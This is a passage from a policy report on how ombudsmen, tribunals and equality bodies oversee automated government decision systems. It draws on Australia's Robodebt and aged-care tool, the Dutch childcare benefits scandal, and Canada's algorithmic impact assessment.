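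The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, has built a technical team. Its head, Wiewiórowski, told the European Parliament in March 2026 that his office had set up a separate AI Act unit, moving some officers from other teams and recruiting more with money that Parliament had helped to secure. The unit built a network of contacts in the institutions it supervises and used it to map systems that might be high-risk. The mapping helped the unit decide what to inspect and which skills it needed.

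The EDPS also began a trial of a regulatory sandbox, in which institutions get help to make an AI system comply with the law. The trial was partly meant to find out whether the office had enough staff and technical skill to run a proper sandbox. Wiewiórowski did not say how many people the unit employs. A national ombudsman could copy the map and the network of contacts fairly cheaply, but the EDPS needed a budget increase to hire its new recruits, and the Irish bodies got no such increase.

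### An investigation of aged-care assessments in Australia

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had earlier investigated Robodebt, recently completed an investigation that shows how much an oversight body can achieve without testing the software. It examined the Integrated Assessment Tool, which helps determine how much government-funded support older people receive at home. An assessor enters information about the person. One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the person's priority. Assessors have no legal authority to replace the result, even when they consider it clinically wrong.

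The government introduced the tool in November 2025, and hundreds of complaints followed. When the ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, it said it would examine the complaints and not the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Critics found this absurd. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the inquiry could miss the central issue.

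The ombudsman published the report on 26 October, about six months later. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes its main finding, that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. The investigators looked at what the law let assessors do and whether published information explained how answers led to results. They also found that the department had followed neither of two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was that people should get a plain explanation of an automated decision and a way to have it reviewed, and that the public should be able to see the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

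The department defended the tool by saying it had tried out the questions in 22,000 live assessments in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the funding algorithm. The ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A non-specialist can check for this problem in any validation study by asking which version the agency tested.

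The critics were partly right, because the ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or find out how many people had received a wrong one. The Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers of the assessments upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59 per cent of those they decided. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These figures don't show how many of all the results were wrong either, because the people who persisted, as with other appeals, may have had unusually strong cases.

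The most important fault, however, was in the law rather than the calculation. The ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and publish an independent review of the algorithms in the first half of that year. A Senate committee then called for a law allowing assessors to override the tool (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

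The Idaho judge who reviewed the state's care-budget tool examined the data in much more depth than the ombudsman did and could order changes, but only after four years of expensive litigation. The ombudsman took six months and cost the complainants nothing. With even one statistician, the ombudsman could also have estimated the missing error rate by having clinicians repeat a random sample of assessments without seeing the tool's results.

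### Sharing specialists

Employing one specialist at €90,000 a year in each of Europe's roughly 210 rights authorities would cost about €19 million a year. A shared team of 20 would cost €1.8 million a year and, at 200 working days per specialist, could give each authority 19 days a year, which might be enough for one modest investigation. Some authorities would never ask for help, leaving more time for the others.

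Article 84 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test systems and give independent technical advice, but sets no deadline. Only the Commission, the Act's board of national representatives and market surveillance authorities can request this advice, so an equality body would have to persuade its market surveillance authority to ask. Letting equality bodies and other rights bodies request it directly would be a small change to the law, and would help most in countries where the market surveillance authority itself has few specialists.

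A shared laboratory is best at work that is the same across countries, such as setting up a copy of a system, generating test claims and measuring differences between groups. Its staff would know little about Portuguese housing law or what Finnish caseworkers do with a score. The national body has to supply this knowledge, so it needs at least one person who can explain the legal question to engineers and understand their answer.

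Training can produce more specialists. The Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by Equality bodies* describes a 2024–2026 project for equality bodies in Belgium, Finland and Portugal, funded by the EU and the Council of Europe. The project offers training, policy guidelines and studies of how each country's administration uses AI. It has also produced a step-by-step method that helps caseworkers recognise when a complaint may involve AI, investigate possible discrimination and choose a remedy.

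Staff from equality bodies tested a draft of the method in Brussels in April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026). The final version is available in six languages, so bodies outside the three countries can use it too. Nobody appears to have measured whether trained caseworkers find more discrimination. Equality bodies also lose expertise when trained staff leave, a particular risk for Unia, which was facing a budget cut when it took part in the project.

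Universities can help in a similar way. Brent Mittelstadt, a professor at Oxford, wrote a guide for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, on using the AI Act to investigate bias. Germany's anti-discrimination agency paid for the guide, which explains the common statistical measures of fairness and how to use the rights to documentation and testing. *Algorithmic bias risk management Methodology* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) sets out a public method for managing bias that Estonia's justice ministry worked on with Cybernetica, a technology company.

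One expert can write a guide for hundreds of caseworkers, but they would need more than a guide to examine a particular fraud model. For that work, a body would need an agreement with a university before a case arises, covering payment, deadlines and conflicts of interest. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 would also bind the academics, so they might be unable to publish their findings, which could make the work less attractive to them than ordinary research.

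### AI tools instead of technical staff

AI tools could reduce the shortage faster than any of these arrangements. Current models can read a large program and explain its rules in plain language, or write and run a statistical comparison. A caseworker could give one the benefit regulations and the agency's source code and ask where they differ. In the earlier example of the woman paid every four weeks, the model would probably flag that the code adds up paydays although the law requires a conversion.

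The caseworker can check such a finding with a calculator and one real claim, so a false alarm wastes perhaps an hour. Faults that the model misses are more dangerous, because a body might close the case when the model reports no problem. The body could estimate this risk the way an agency can test its human reviewers, by asking a programmer to plant known mistakes in a copy of the code and counting how many the model finds.

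Statistics are harder to delegate, because a correct calculation can answer the wrong question. Suppose the equality body in the housing example gives a model the agency's data and asks whether the software treats people born abroad differently. The model divides the claimants by where they live:

| | Born abroad | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the capital | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 600 of 6,000 (10%) |
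| Flagged elsewhere | 50 of 2,000 (2.5%) | 600 of 24,000 (2.5%) |
| Total | 850 of 10,000 (8.5%) | 1,200 of 30,000 (4%) |

Within each area, the software flags both groups at the same rate. The model's output might correctly show that the difference disappears after adjusting for location, and a caseworker might then drop the complaint. But the software may be flagging people because they live in the capital, which puts those born abroad at a disadvantage. Whether this is indirect discrimination depends on whether the agency has a good reason for treating the capital differently. A lawyer has to recognise that question and ask the agency for evidence that fraud is four times as common there.

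These tools also raise confidentiality problems. The AI Act requires those who apply it to protect trade secrets, including source code, and claimants' files contain medical and financial details. A caseworker should not paste any of this material into a free chatbot. The body needs either a contract that prevents the provider from keeping the material or a model that runs on the body's own computers, and somebody has to set this up.

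An agency will probably challenge any finding that rests on AI, so the oversight body should keep the code that the model wrote. The agency can then use it to reproduce the result from the same data. The body could also pay a statistician to check the analysis before publication. Five days at €800 a day would cost €4,000, which even a small ombudsman's office might afford a few times a year. Neither the statistician nor the AI can start work until the agency or the market surveillance authority hands over the data.

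## How a known error continues after people win their cases

Many faults in automated systems first become known when one person wins an appeal. The agency corrects that person's award but may leave the rule that caused the mistake unchanged.

A successful appeal changes the system only if somebody notices that the mistake came from a rule and not from an unusual file, and the news reaches an official who can change the software and has a reason to. The agency then has to find everyone else the rule affected and decide their cases again. Because a tribunal's ruling ordinarily binds the agency only in the case of the person who appealed, an agency can obey every ruling against it without taking any of these steps. Australia's welfare agency did this for about three years in the scheme that became known as Robodebt.

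### A year's pay divided by 26

The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. It started a pilot in 2015 and moved the process online in September 2016. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), written by the judge who heads Australia's review tribunal, describes how the scheme worked. The department took the pay that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with the income the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If the department did not get a satisfactory answer, it demanded the money back and added a 10 per cent "recovery fee".

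Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and receives unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $200. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| In each fortnight without work | Using her actual income | Using her average income |
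|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $400 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is $5,200, or $5,720 with the fee, but she owes nothing. The error does not cancel out over the year because she claimed no benefit while she was working, so there is nothing to correct in her favour.

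Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits do not have stable earnings, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later royal commission, points out on Austaxpolicy. Students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic year and the tax year do not line up.

Before 2015, the department also compared tax and benefit records, but staff reviewed the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt left people to find the evidence themselves, going back as far as 2010–11. Someone who had thrown away old payslips could not easily prove that the averaged income was wrong.

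Officials had reason to doubt the method from the start. In December 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Cabinet committee that approved the scheme in March 2015 did not learn of this advice or that the proposal relied on averaging. The scheme was forecast to involve about 867,000 checks and save roughly $1 billion, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the royal commission.

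### The rulings that nobody published

People could appeal a Robodebt demand to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The first tier heard cases in private, normally without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second review, where the department had to appear and the tribunal usually published its reasons.

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the first tier, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had asked the department for its views on several legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled against the method four more times that year. In September the government did not renew his appointment, though the royal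 commission later found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports.

Accounts differ on how many such rulings there were. The royal commission counted 431 between 2016 and 2022, a figure that Kyrou cites with page numbers and The Canberra Times also takes from the report. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, told parliament there had been 424 (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The commission published a corrected edition four days after the first, which might explain his slightly lower number. A figure of 220 also circulates.

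In all 431 cases, the tribunal was not satisfied that the debt was accurate, because the department had used averaging to calculate at least part of it. Only some of the rulings also held that such debts were unlawful. In about 114 other cases the tribunal accepted averaging, but the royal commission found that those decisions did not consider the relevant law. The department therefore lost about 79 per cent of the cases in which the tribunal decided whether to accept averaging.

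The department appealed none of the rulings against it. Carney told the royal commission that the department had "rapidly appealed" other rulings on major policies, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). The department's lawyers concluded that Carney's decision contained no legal error to appeal. Even so, the department did not tell the tribunal about the decision in later cases, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. It continued to use averaging on the ground that some tribunal members still accepted it. In May 2018, an internal recommendation advised against challenging one ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

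The official who managed the appeals branch had not read Carney's ruling, and told the royal commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The staff didn't all need to read every decision, because somebody had already reviewed the important ones. But the department had no way to get an important ruling from its lawyers to its most senior official, who by law had to have regard to it.

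Losing these cases cost the department very little. Robodebt took about $750 million from 381,000 people, or almost $2,000 each, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). If the 431 debts were of average size, losing those cases cost the department about $850,000, roughly 0.1 per cent of what it collected. A published defeat on appeal would have put the rest at risk. Officials who wanted to protect the scheme's savings therefore had a strong reason not to appeal.

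### How officials misled the Ombudsman

By the end of 2016, newspapers were publishing many stories about people disputing their debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative, and the department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how it treated people.

In February the investigators asked the Department of Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. The department sent a document that combined the unfavourable advice of 2014 with new advice that supported averaging. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. In its covering explanation, the department falsely stated that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal and that, after the plan changed, it no longer believed it needed new legislation. The department withheld the instructions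 given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that both statements were false.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law, a month after Carney had privately ruled the opposite. The scheme resumed, and the department could cite an independent finding in its favour.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in March 2026 that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, for misleading officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It cleared the other four people. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because much of the evidence from its hearings could not be used in a criminal trial.

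An investigator with no technical training could have guarded against this deception by asking for the instructions given to the lawyers as well as their advice, and by asking the tribunal for every recent ruling on averaging, though both requests are easier to think of with hindsight. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of its communications with an agency it is investigating. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has implemented the recommendations about agencies' responses to the Ombudsman.

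### How the scheme ended

Carney's 2018 journal article about the scheme alarmed some public servants. The Department of Social Services asked a law firm for advice. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permitted, but nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

Two women then sued in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. The department cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt before the court could rule on averaging. It dropped most of Deanna Amato's debt too, but her case continued because she had also claimed interest on a tax refund the department had seized. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging broke the law. The government conceded Amato's case that November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, and the court declared her debt invalid.

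The government stopped relying on averaging alone and in 2020 cancelled the affected debts and promised refunds. It also settled a class action. The judge who approved the settlement wrote, in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman later quoted, that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed against them.

The litigation continued after the settlement. According to a timeline on North Coast Voices, the royal commission uncovered documents that the government had not handed over during the class action, and the claimants appealed in September 2024 to add claims against officials. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another $475 million. Parliament was still passing legislation about those payments in September 2026 (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)).

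### Full repayment in the Netherlands

People who challenged Robodebt's use of income averaging usually won their appeals, but the agency ignored the rulings. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents lost for years because the courts agreed with the tax agency.

The Dutch tax authority pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and later checks what the parents spent. Parents who could not prove they had paid the rest in full often had to return the whole year's benefit. In an invented example, childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers €8,000. A mother should pay the other €2,000 but can prove only €1,500. The authority would reclaim all €8,000, even though the child had attended and the nursery had received €9,500.

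The tax authority argued that the law gave it no choice. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years, so an appeal could succeed only if the parent found the missing receipts. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and ruled that the law allowed the authority to base the benefit on the costs a parent had actually paid, and to consider the family's circumstances before reclaiming money. Under this ruling, the mother in the example would keep 95 per cent of her benefit and repay €400. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

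In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman had already criticised the tax authority's harsh treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, for which they waited more than two years. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, concluded in an internal memo that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate a group of parents. Managers set the memo aside. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that parliament, the government and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

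The repayment rule determined how much a mistake cost parents, though many accounts treat the scandal as one about a discriminatory algorithm. The algorithm, a statistical model, only influenced which applications the authority checked more closely. Pi and colleagues note that it counted foreign or dual nationality as a risk factor, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. Human investigators also selected whole groups of parents for checks, such as everyone who used a childminding agency the investigators suspected of fraud.

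To separate the two kinds of harm, suppose two families both have the €500 gap in their receipts. The authority checks 5 per cent of families like the first but, because of the model, 10 per cent of families like the second.

| Average loss per family | Full repayment | Proportionate repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a check | €400 | €20 |
| 10% chance of a check | €800 | €40 |

Removing the discrimination would halve the second family's average loss, but the family could still face an €8,000 bill. Changing the repayment rule would cut both families' losses by 95 per cent, but the second would still lose twice as much as the first, so both changes are needed. The figures don't include the insult of being treated as a suspect because of one's nationality, which no change to the repayment rule would have removed.

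The courts could see the repayment rule in every file, but not the model. Parents who did not know that the model had scored them had no reason to complain about it. Individual appeals might therefore have corrected the repayment rule much earlier, but they probably would not have corrected the model.

### Whether technical knowledge was missing

People could find Robodebt's main fault without reading its code. Carney identified it from the law and the department's description of its method, and the department's own lawyers had reached much the same conclusion before the scheme began. Many people who received demands also understood it, because they knew they had not been paid that money in those weeks.

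The department lacked some basic numeracy. The appeals manager told the royal commission that officials believed they could rely on tax data when they could not reach an employer, and conceded that in hindsight this was "a flawed assumption". The data were mostly accurate for annual income but were a poor guide to income in any one fortnight. Officials would have seen the difference if they had spent a few hours comparing the data with some real payslips in a spreadsheet.

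The department could also have measured the extent of the error by obtaining payslips for a random sample of averaged debts. This would have required no specialist, and it would have shown whether the tribunal was seeing only unusual cases.

The Dutch repayment rule was a purely legal question. The risk model is a better example of a technical problem, although a list of its inputs would have been enough to raise concern about its use of nationality. Working out how much nationality changed the results, and whether other inputs had a similar effect, would have required statistical skills.

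More technical staff would have prevented little of the harm in either country, because the people who knew about the errors lacked the power or, in some cases, the will to correct them. Extra staff might even have made Robodebt run more smoothly. They would help more with biased fraud models and other systems whose errors do not show up in a single file.

### How institutions resist

Officials do not have to lie in order to keep a faulty system. Pi and colleagues examined 43 disputes over AI and sorted the responses of the organisations under challenge into six types:

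- **Denying responsibility**, for instance by blaming the supplier or the AI itself. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
- **Denying or playing down the harm.** Arkansas officials pointed out that some people had gained hours of home care, although nearly half had lost them.
- **Restricting who can complain, when and where.** Arkansas also argued that people had to finish the agency's own appeals before going to court.
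- **Defending the system** as more objective or efficient than staff, or blaming the staff who used it.
- **Keeping the workings secret**, as Idaho did with its formula for care budgets.
- **Conceding a little, or slowly.** An organisation may correct the claimants' own cases, make minor changes, or postpone a reform that a court has ordered.

Robodebt fits the last type best. Every person who won a first-tier appeal got a corrected debt, which removed the person with the strongest reason to continue from the dispute. Each correction was proper in itself, so the department did not visibly defy the tribunal at any single moment.

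According to the study, clear evidence of who caused the harm matters most at the beginning of a challenge. After a victory, the outcome depends more on whether anyone can enforce it, which can take a long time, as it did with Idaho's care budgets. Four disputes ended within a year, including the one over the algorithm that Britain used to set school-leaving grades in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate, its source was obvious, and the organisation had a cheap alternative. British ministers, for example, could use the grades that teachers had predicted. By contrast, the Australian government would have had to give up $1 billion in expected savings.

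The researchers chose well-documented disputes from public sources, so the 43 cases cannot show how often organisations respond in each way. An agency that quietly fixed its software after the first complaint would probably not appear in the study.

### What agencies learn from the cases they lose

In 2024, after the royal commission, the Commonwealth Ombudsman studied how four Australian agencies use tribunal outcomes. These agencies handle benefits, immigration, disability support and workers' compensation, and accounted for almost 96 per cent of new tribunal cases between July 2023 and May 2024. The investigators read the agencies' procedures and conducted 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff.

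All four agencies were generally committed to sharing lessons from reviews, but most had no agency-wide way of acting on them. Only the disability and workers' compensation agencies had an overall plan for learning from reviews, and neither had published it. Agencies often left this learning to fairly junior lawyers, who treated each ruling as the end of one case. The agencies learned least from cases they settled, though an agency is most likely to settle when it expects to lose.

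The Ombudsman recommended that senior executives receive a quarterly report on trends in rulings and settlements, including how often the tribunal overturned the agency's decisions. Agencies would then set targets for improvement and report on them to the agency head. These steps are sensible and would cost little. Because the study looked mainly at procedures, it does not show whether agencies with better plans went on to make fewer mistakes. A report to executives would have done little to stop Robodebt if the executives had wanted the scheme to continue.

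While the Ombudsman was finishing the study, a dispute over a different calculation tested the department's attitude. Before December 2020, payslip dates often did not match benefit fortnights, so staff divided the pay equally among the days it covered and counted each day's share in the fortnight containing that day. This practice, called income apportionment, used real payslips for short periods, so its errors were usually much smaller than Robodebt's. But it could still move earnings into the wrong fortnight, for example if someone worked all their shifts in the first week of a pay period. The Ombudsman published two critical reports on the practice in 2023.

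In August 2024 the tribunal's FTXB decision cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating the affected debts. In October the department announced that it would keep reviewing debts under its own interpretation of the law. The Ombudsman added a postscript about this to the study, noting its significance for every agency.

Unlike in Robodebt, the department stated its position publicly, so lawyers and members of parliament could dispute it. An agency may have good reasons to think a tribunal is wrong about a difficult statute, but it should then get a court to settle the question. Collecting debts under the disputed reading in the meantime is hard to justify. Parliament settled the question in late 2025, but did so by changing the law retrospectively in the government's favour. It validated the old method and provided for small payments to the people affected.

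### Australia's reforms up to late 2026

In October 2024, the government replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. The new tribunal must publish any decision that involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for policy. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in its cases. The president can also send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three senior members, whose decisions other members must normally take into account. The tribunal can now order an agency to attend a hearing.

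Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors the whole system of review. An earlier government had stopped funding it in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

While the law was still a bill, Kyrou was confident that these changes together would have stopped Robodebt, probably in March 2017. Somebody would have told the president about Carney's ruling, and the president would have sent the next similar case to the panel. Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have settled that case on generous terms before the panel decided it. The president could still have alerted ministers and the council, but neither could have forced the department to stop.

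Parliament then amended the bill to keep two stages of review for benefit cases. The Administrative Review Council's 2025 *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* explains that the department still usually takes no part in the first stage. It also asks whether the limits on sending benefit cases to the panel are appropriate. The arrangement that let the department avoid Carney's hearing is therefore still in place, although the tribunal can now override it.

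Reform of automated decision-making itself has been much slower. The royal commission's two recommendations on automation were for a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated decisions. The health department had not followed them in its aged-care tool. The government accepted both recommendations in full, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed them as "ongoing".

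In July 2026 the government announced that it would regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the framework was one of the government's priorities for AI. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a separate bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to assess risks before automating, to tell people about automated decisions and explain them, and to let staff override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Private members' bills rarely pass without government support. More than three years after the royal commission reported,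 Australia had changed how people challenge decisions but had not yet passed the general law on automation that the commission proposed.

### Rules that would force a response

Publishing rulings is the easiest reform. It lets a lawyer in Perth use an argument that worked in Brisbane, and lets journalists and researchers count how often a rule fails. Benefit cases contain private medical and family details, so the tribunal has to remove names and sometimes other details. Somebody also has to decide which rulings are significant. Publishing all of them would avoid that choice, and software can now sort thousands of decisions by the rule in dispute. But publication alone does not require the agency to do anything, and a case that settles produces no ruling.

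If the tribunal rejected a general method, a stronger rule would require the agency to appeal to a higher court or stop using the method altogether within perhaps 60 days. The US Social Security Administration offers a partial model. In the early 1980s it openly refused to apply some appeal court rulings to other disability claimants. Under regulations it adopted in 1990, it publishes a notice when an appeal court's reading of the law conflicts with its own, and generally applies the court's reading to other claims in that court's region.

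The main objection is that one tribunal member could change national policy by mistake. Members also disagree, as they did over averaging. The duty could therefore begin only after a senior panel's ruling, or after several members had independently reached the same conclusion. An appeal also puts the person who won through a longer and more frightening case, so the agency should pay their legal costs and let them keep the money whatever the higher court decides. Australia's tax office already has a programme for test cases, which the Ombudsman recommends to other agencies.

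Stopping the method protects only future claimants. To help people already affected, the agency has to review all similar cases without waiting for people to ask. This is relatively easy if its records show which decisions used the faulty rule, but can be an enormous task if they don't. After losing a case about people whose distress prevents them from travelling, Britain's benefits department announced in 2018 that it would review about 1.6 million disability claims.

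Governments have some reason to worry about the cost of correcting an error for everyone it affected. In Britain, a court's new reading of benefit law generally helps other claimants only from the date of the ruling. This rule makes budgets more predictable, but it also means that an agency can save money by delaying a test case. Limiting back payments to a fixed period, perhaps the six years before the first ruling against the agency, would control the cost more fairly.

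The agency also has to choose between speed and precision. Australia cancelled debts calculated from averaged income as a group, including those of some people who had been overpaid. The Netherlands promised affected parents a flat €30,000 and then assessed many of their further losses individually, which took years. When the agency caused the error and cannot easily tell who owes what, cancelling the debts seems better than making people prove their case again.

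The most drastic rule would suspend a method automatically when it loses too often. For example, the agency might have to stop using a method once the tribunal has decided 20 cases about it and rejected it in at least 11. If each ruling independently had a 79 per cent chance of going against the method, as with averaging, the rule would trigger more than 99 per cent of the time. If the chance were only 30 per cent, it would trigger by accident about 2 per cent of the time. Rechecking as new cases arrived would produce more false alarms, so the agency should be able to ask a court to lift the suspension.

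The rate has to cover a single method, because a rule that counted every appeal the agency lost would have suspended Britain's main disability benefit, where claimants win most hearings for many unrelated reasons. A high rate is only a reason to investigate, since the share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the share of all decisions that are wrong. Settlements should count as losses unless the agency can show that it settled for another reason. Otherwise, it could keep the rate low by settling with anyone likely to win.

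Suspension should apply only to actions that hurt people, such as collecting a debt or stopping a payment. Switching off the software that pays benefits would harm the claimants the rule is supposed to protect. Suspending debt collection would let some people who owe money keep it for longer, and a few might spend it and never repay. In Robodebt this drawback would have been small, because the department could have resumed collection if a court had found averaging lawful.

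## Supervising whole systems with limited expertise

Robodebt's officials never had to prove that income averaging worked before they sent out demands. Governments can supervise automated systems without waiting for complaints by making agencies assess a system before they use it, list it publicly, or open it to auditors. Most of this supervision produces documents, which help only if someone can tell whether they are right. An older and simpler method is to have experienced caseworkers decide a sample of cases again, which mainly requires knowing the rules.

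### Proof and approval before use

Green argues that human review gives bad systems false legitimacy, and proposes requiring agencies to get approval in two stages before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. To be trusted, the algorithm must be rigorously tested on the actual task, with its source code and training data open to examination. The standard rises with the harm a mistake would do.

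If decisions need little discretion and the algorithm has passed its tests, software can make most of them. A well-tested benefit calculator would qualify. If decisions need a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In intermediate cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

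The agency would have to produce that research before launch. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments with ordinary people, then running experiments with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring afterwards. None of the policies in Green's 2022 survey required an agency to test beforehand how well its staff and software work together.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting and then votes. State and federal agencies would instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they had responded, as they already do for new regulations.

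Councillors would then have to judge whether a validation study is sound, and few have a statistician to ask. Green accepts that meaningful public participation in these decisions is still an unsolved problem. Members of the public would catch some faults by commenting. For example, if Arkansas had published the list of health conditions its care algorithm counted, a diabetic or a nurse might have noticed what was missing. But nobody could tell from a list of a fraud model's inputs that the model is slightly too harsh on one group.

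A council could make its task easier by setting the pass mark before the test. It might require the software to make fewer mistakes than the agency's current staff on the same 400 cases. An outside expert would then only have to confirm that the agency ran the test properly, and the councillors could understand the result themselves.

Approval is open to a complaint like the one Green makes about human review, because an agency can point to the vote whenever someone criticises the system. A majority may also be happy with a fraud model that mostly burdens immigrants who cannot vote. A council that meets once a month cannot approve every update to a language model, so it would have to define in advance which changes need a new vote. Still, the proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. Houston's school district might have hesitated to buy secret teacher ratings if it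 had first had to defend them in public with evidence.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has required federal departments to assess automated systems since 2019. The rules also apply when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department cannot avoid them by having an officer sign off on the decision. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI regulation, reports that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the current version.

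The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that the department fills in. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, covering topics such as the data, the kind of decision and whether the effects are reversible. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover the department's precautions. If the department scores at least 80 per cent on precautions, it can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's level.

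| Level | Share of maximum | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Publish the assessment, test for bias, monitor results, tell people how to challenge a decision |
| II | 26–50% | Have an expert review the system and publish at least a summary |
| III | 51–75% | Leave the final decision to a person, and get approval from the head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Consult more experts and get approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

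A small difference in the score can determine whether a department must leave the final decision to a person. Suppose a project scores 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, which puts it at Level III, where this is required. Good precautions reduce the score to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, which puts the project at Level II, where it is not. Rewarding precautions is reasonable, but the department scores its own precautions.

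The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the correct one. This is strict about precautions, because a department gets no credit for any it cannot confirm, but it rewards departments for not knowing their risks. A department with 88 risk points would be at Level III, but if it did not know the answers worth five of those points, it would score 83 and be at Level II. Scoring unknown risks at the maximum would give departments a reason to find out.

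The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* include a system that sorts employment insurance claims for recalculation. The system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so it needed no expert review and the department did not have to notify claimants. Officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it, but claimants who have heard nothing about the system have little reason to ask.

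A Level II system needs only one expert reviewer. In one assessment, Public Services and Procurement Canada lists eligible reviewers, including government specialists, academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations and contracted companies. A small department can therefore use outside experts instead of employing its own, though a company that hopes for more contracts may be too lenient.

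AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy of the 2023 text, also requires departments to keep every released version of a supplier's software and to reserve the right to let outsiders audit it. Houston's contract had no such terms. The directive requires departments to tell people about existing options for appeal, but it doesn't create new ones.

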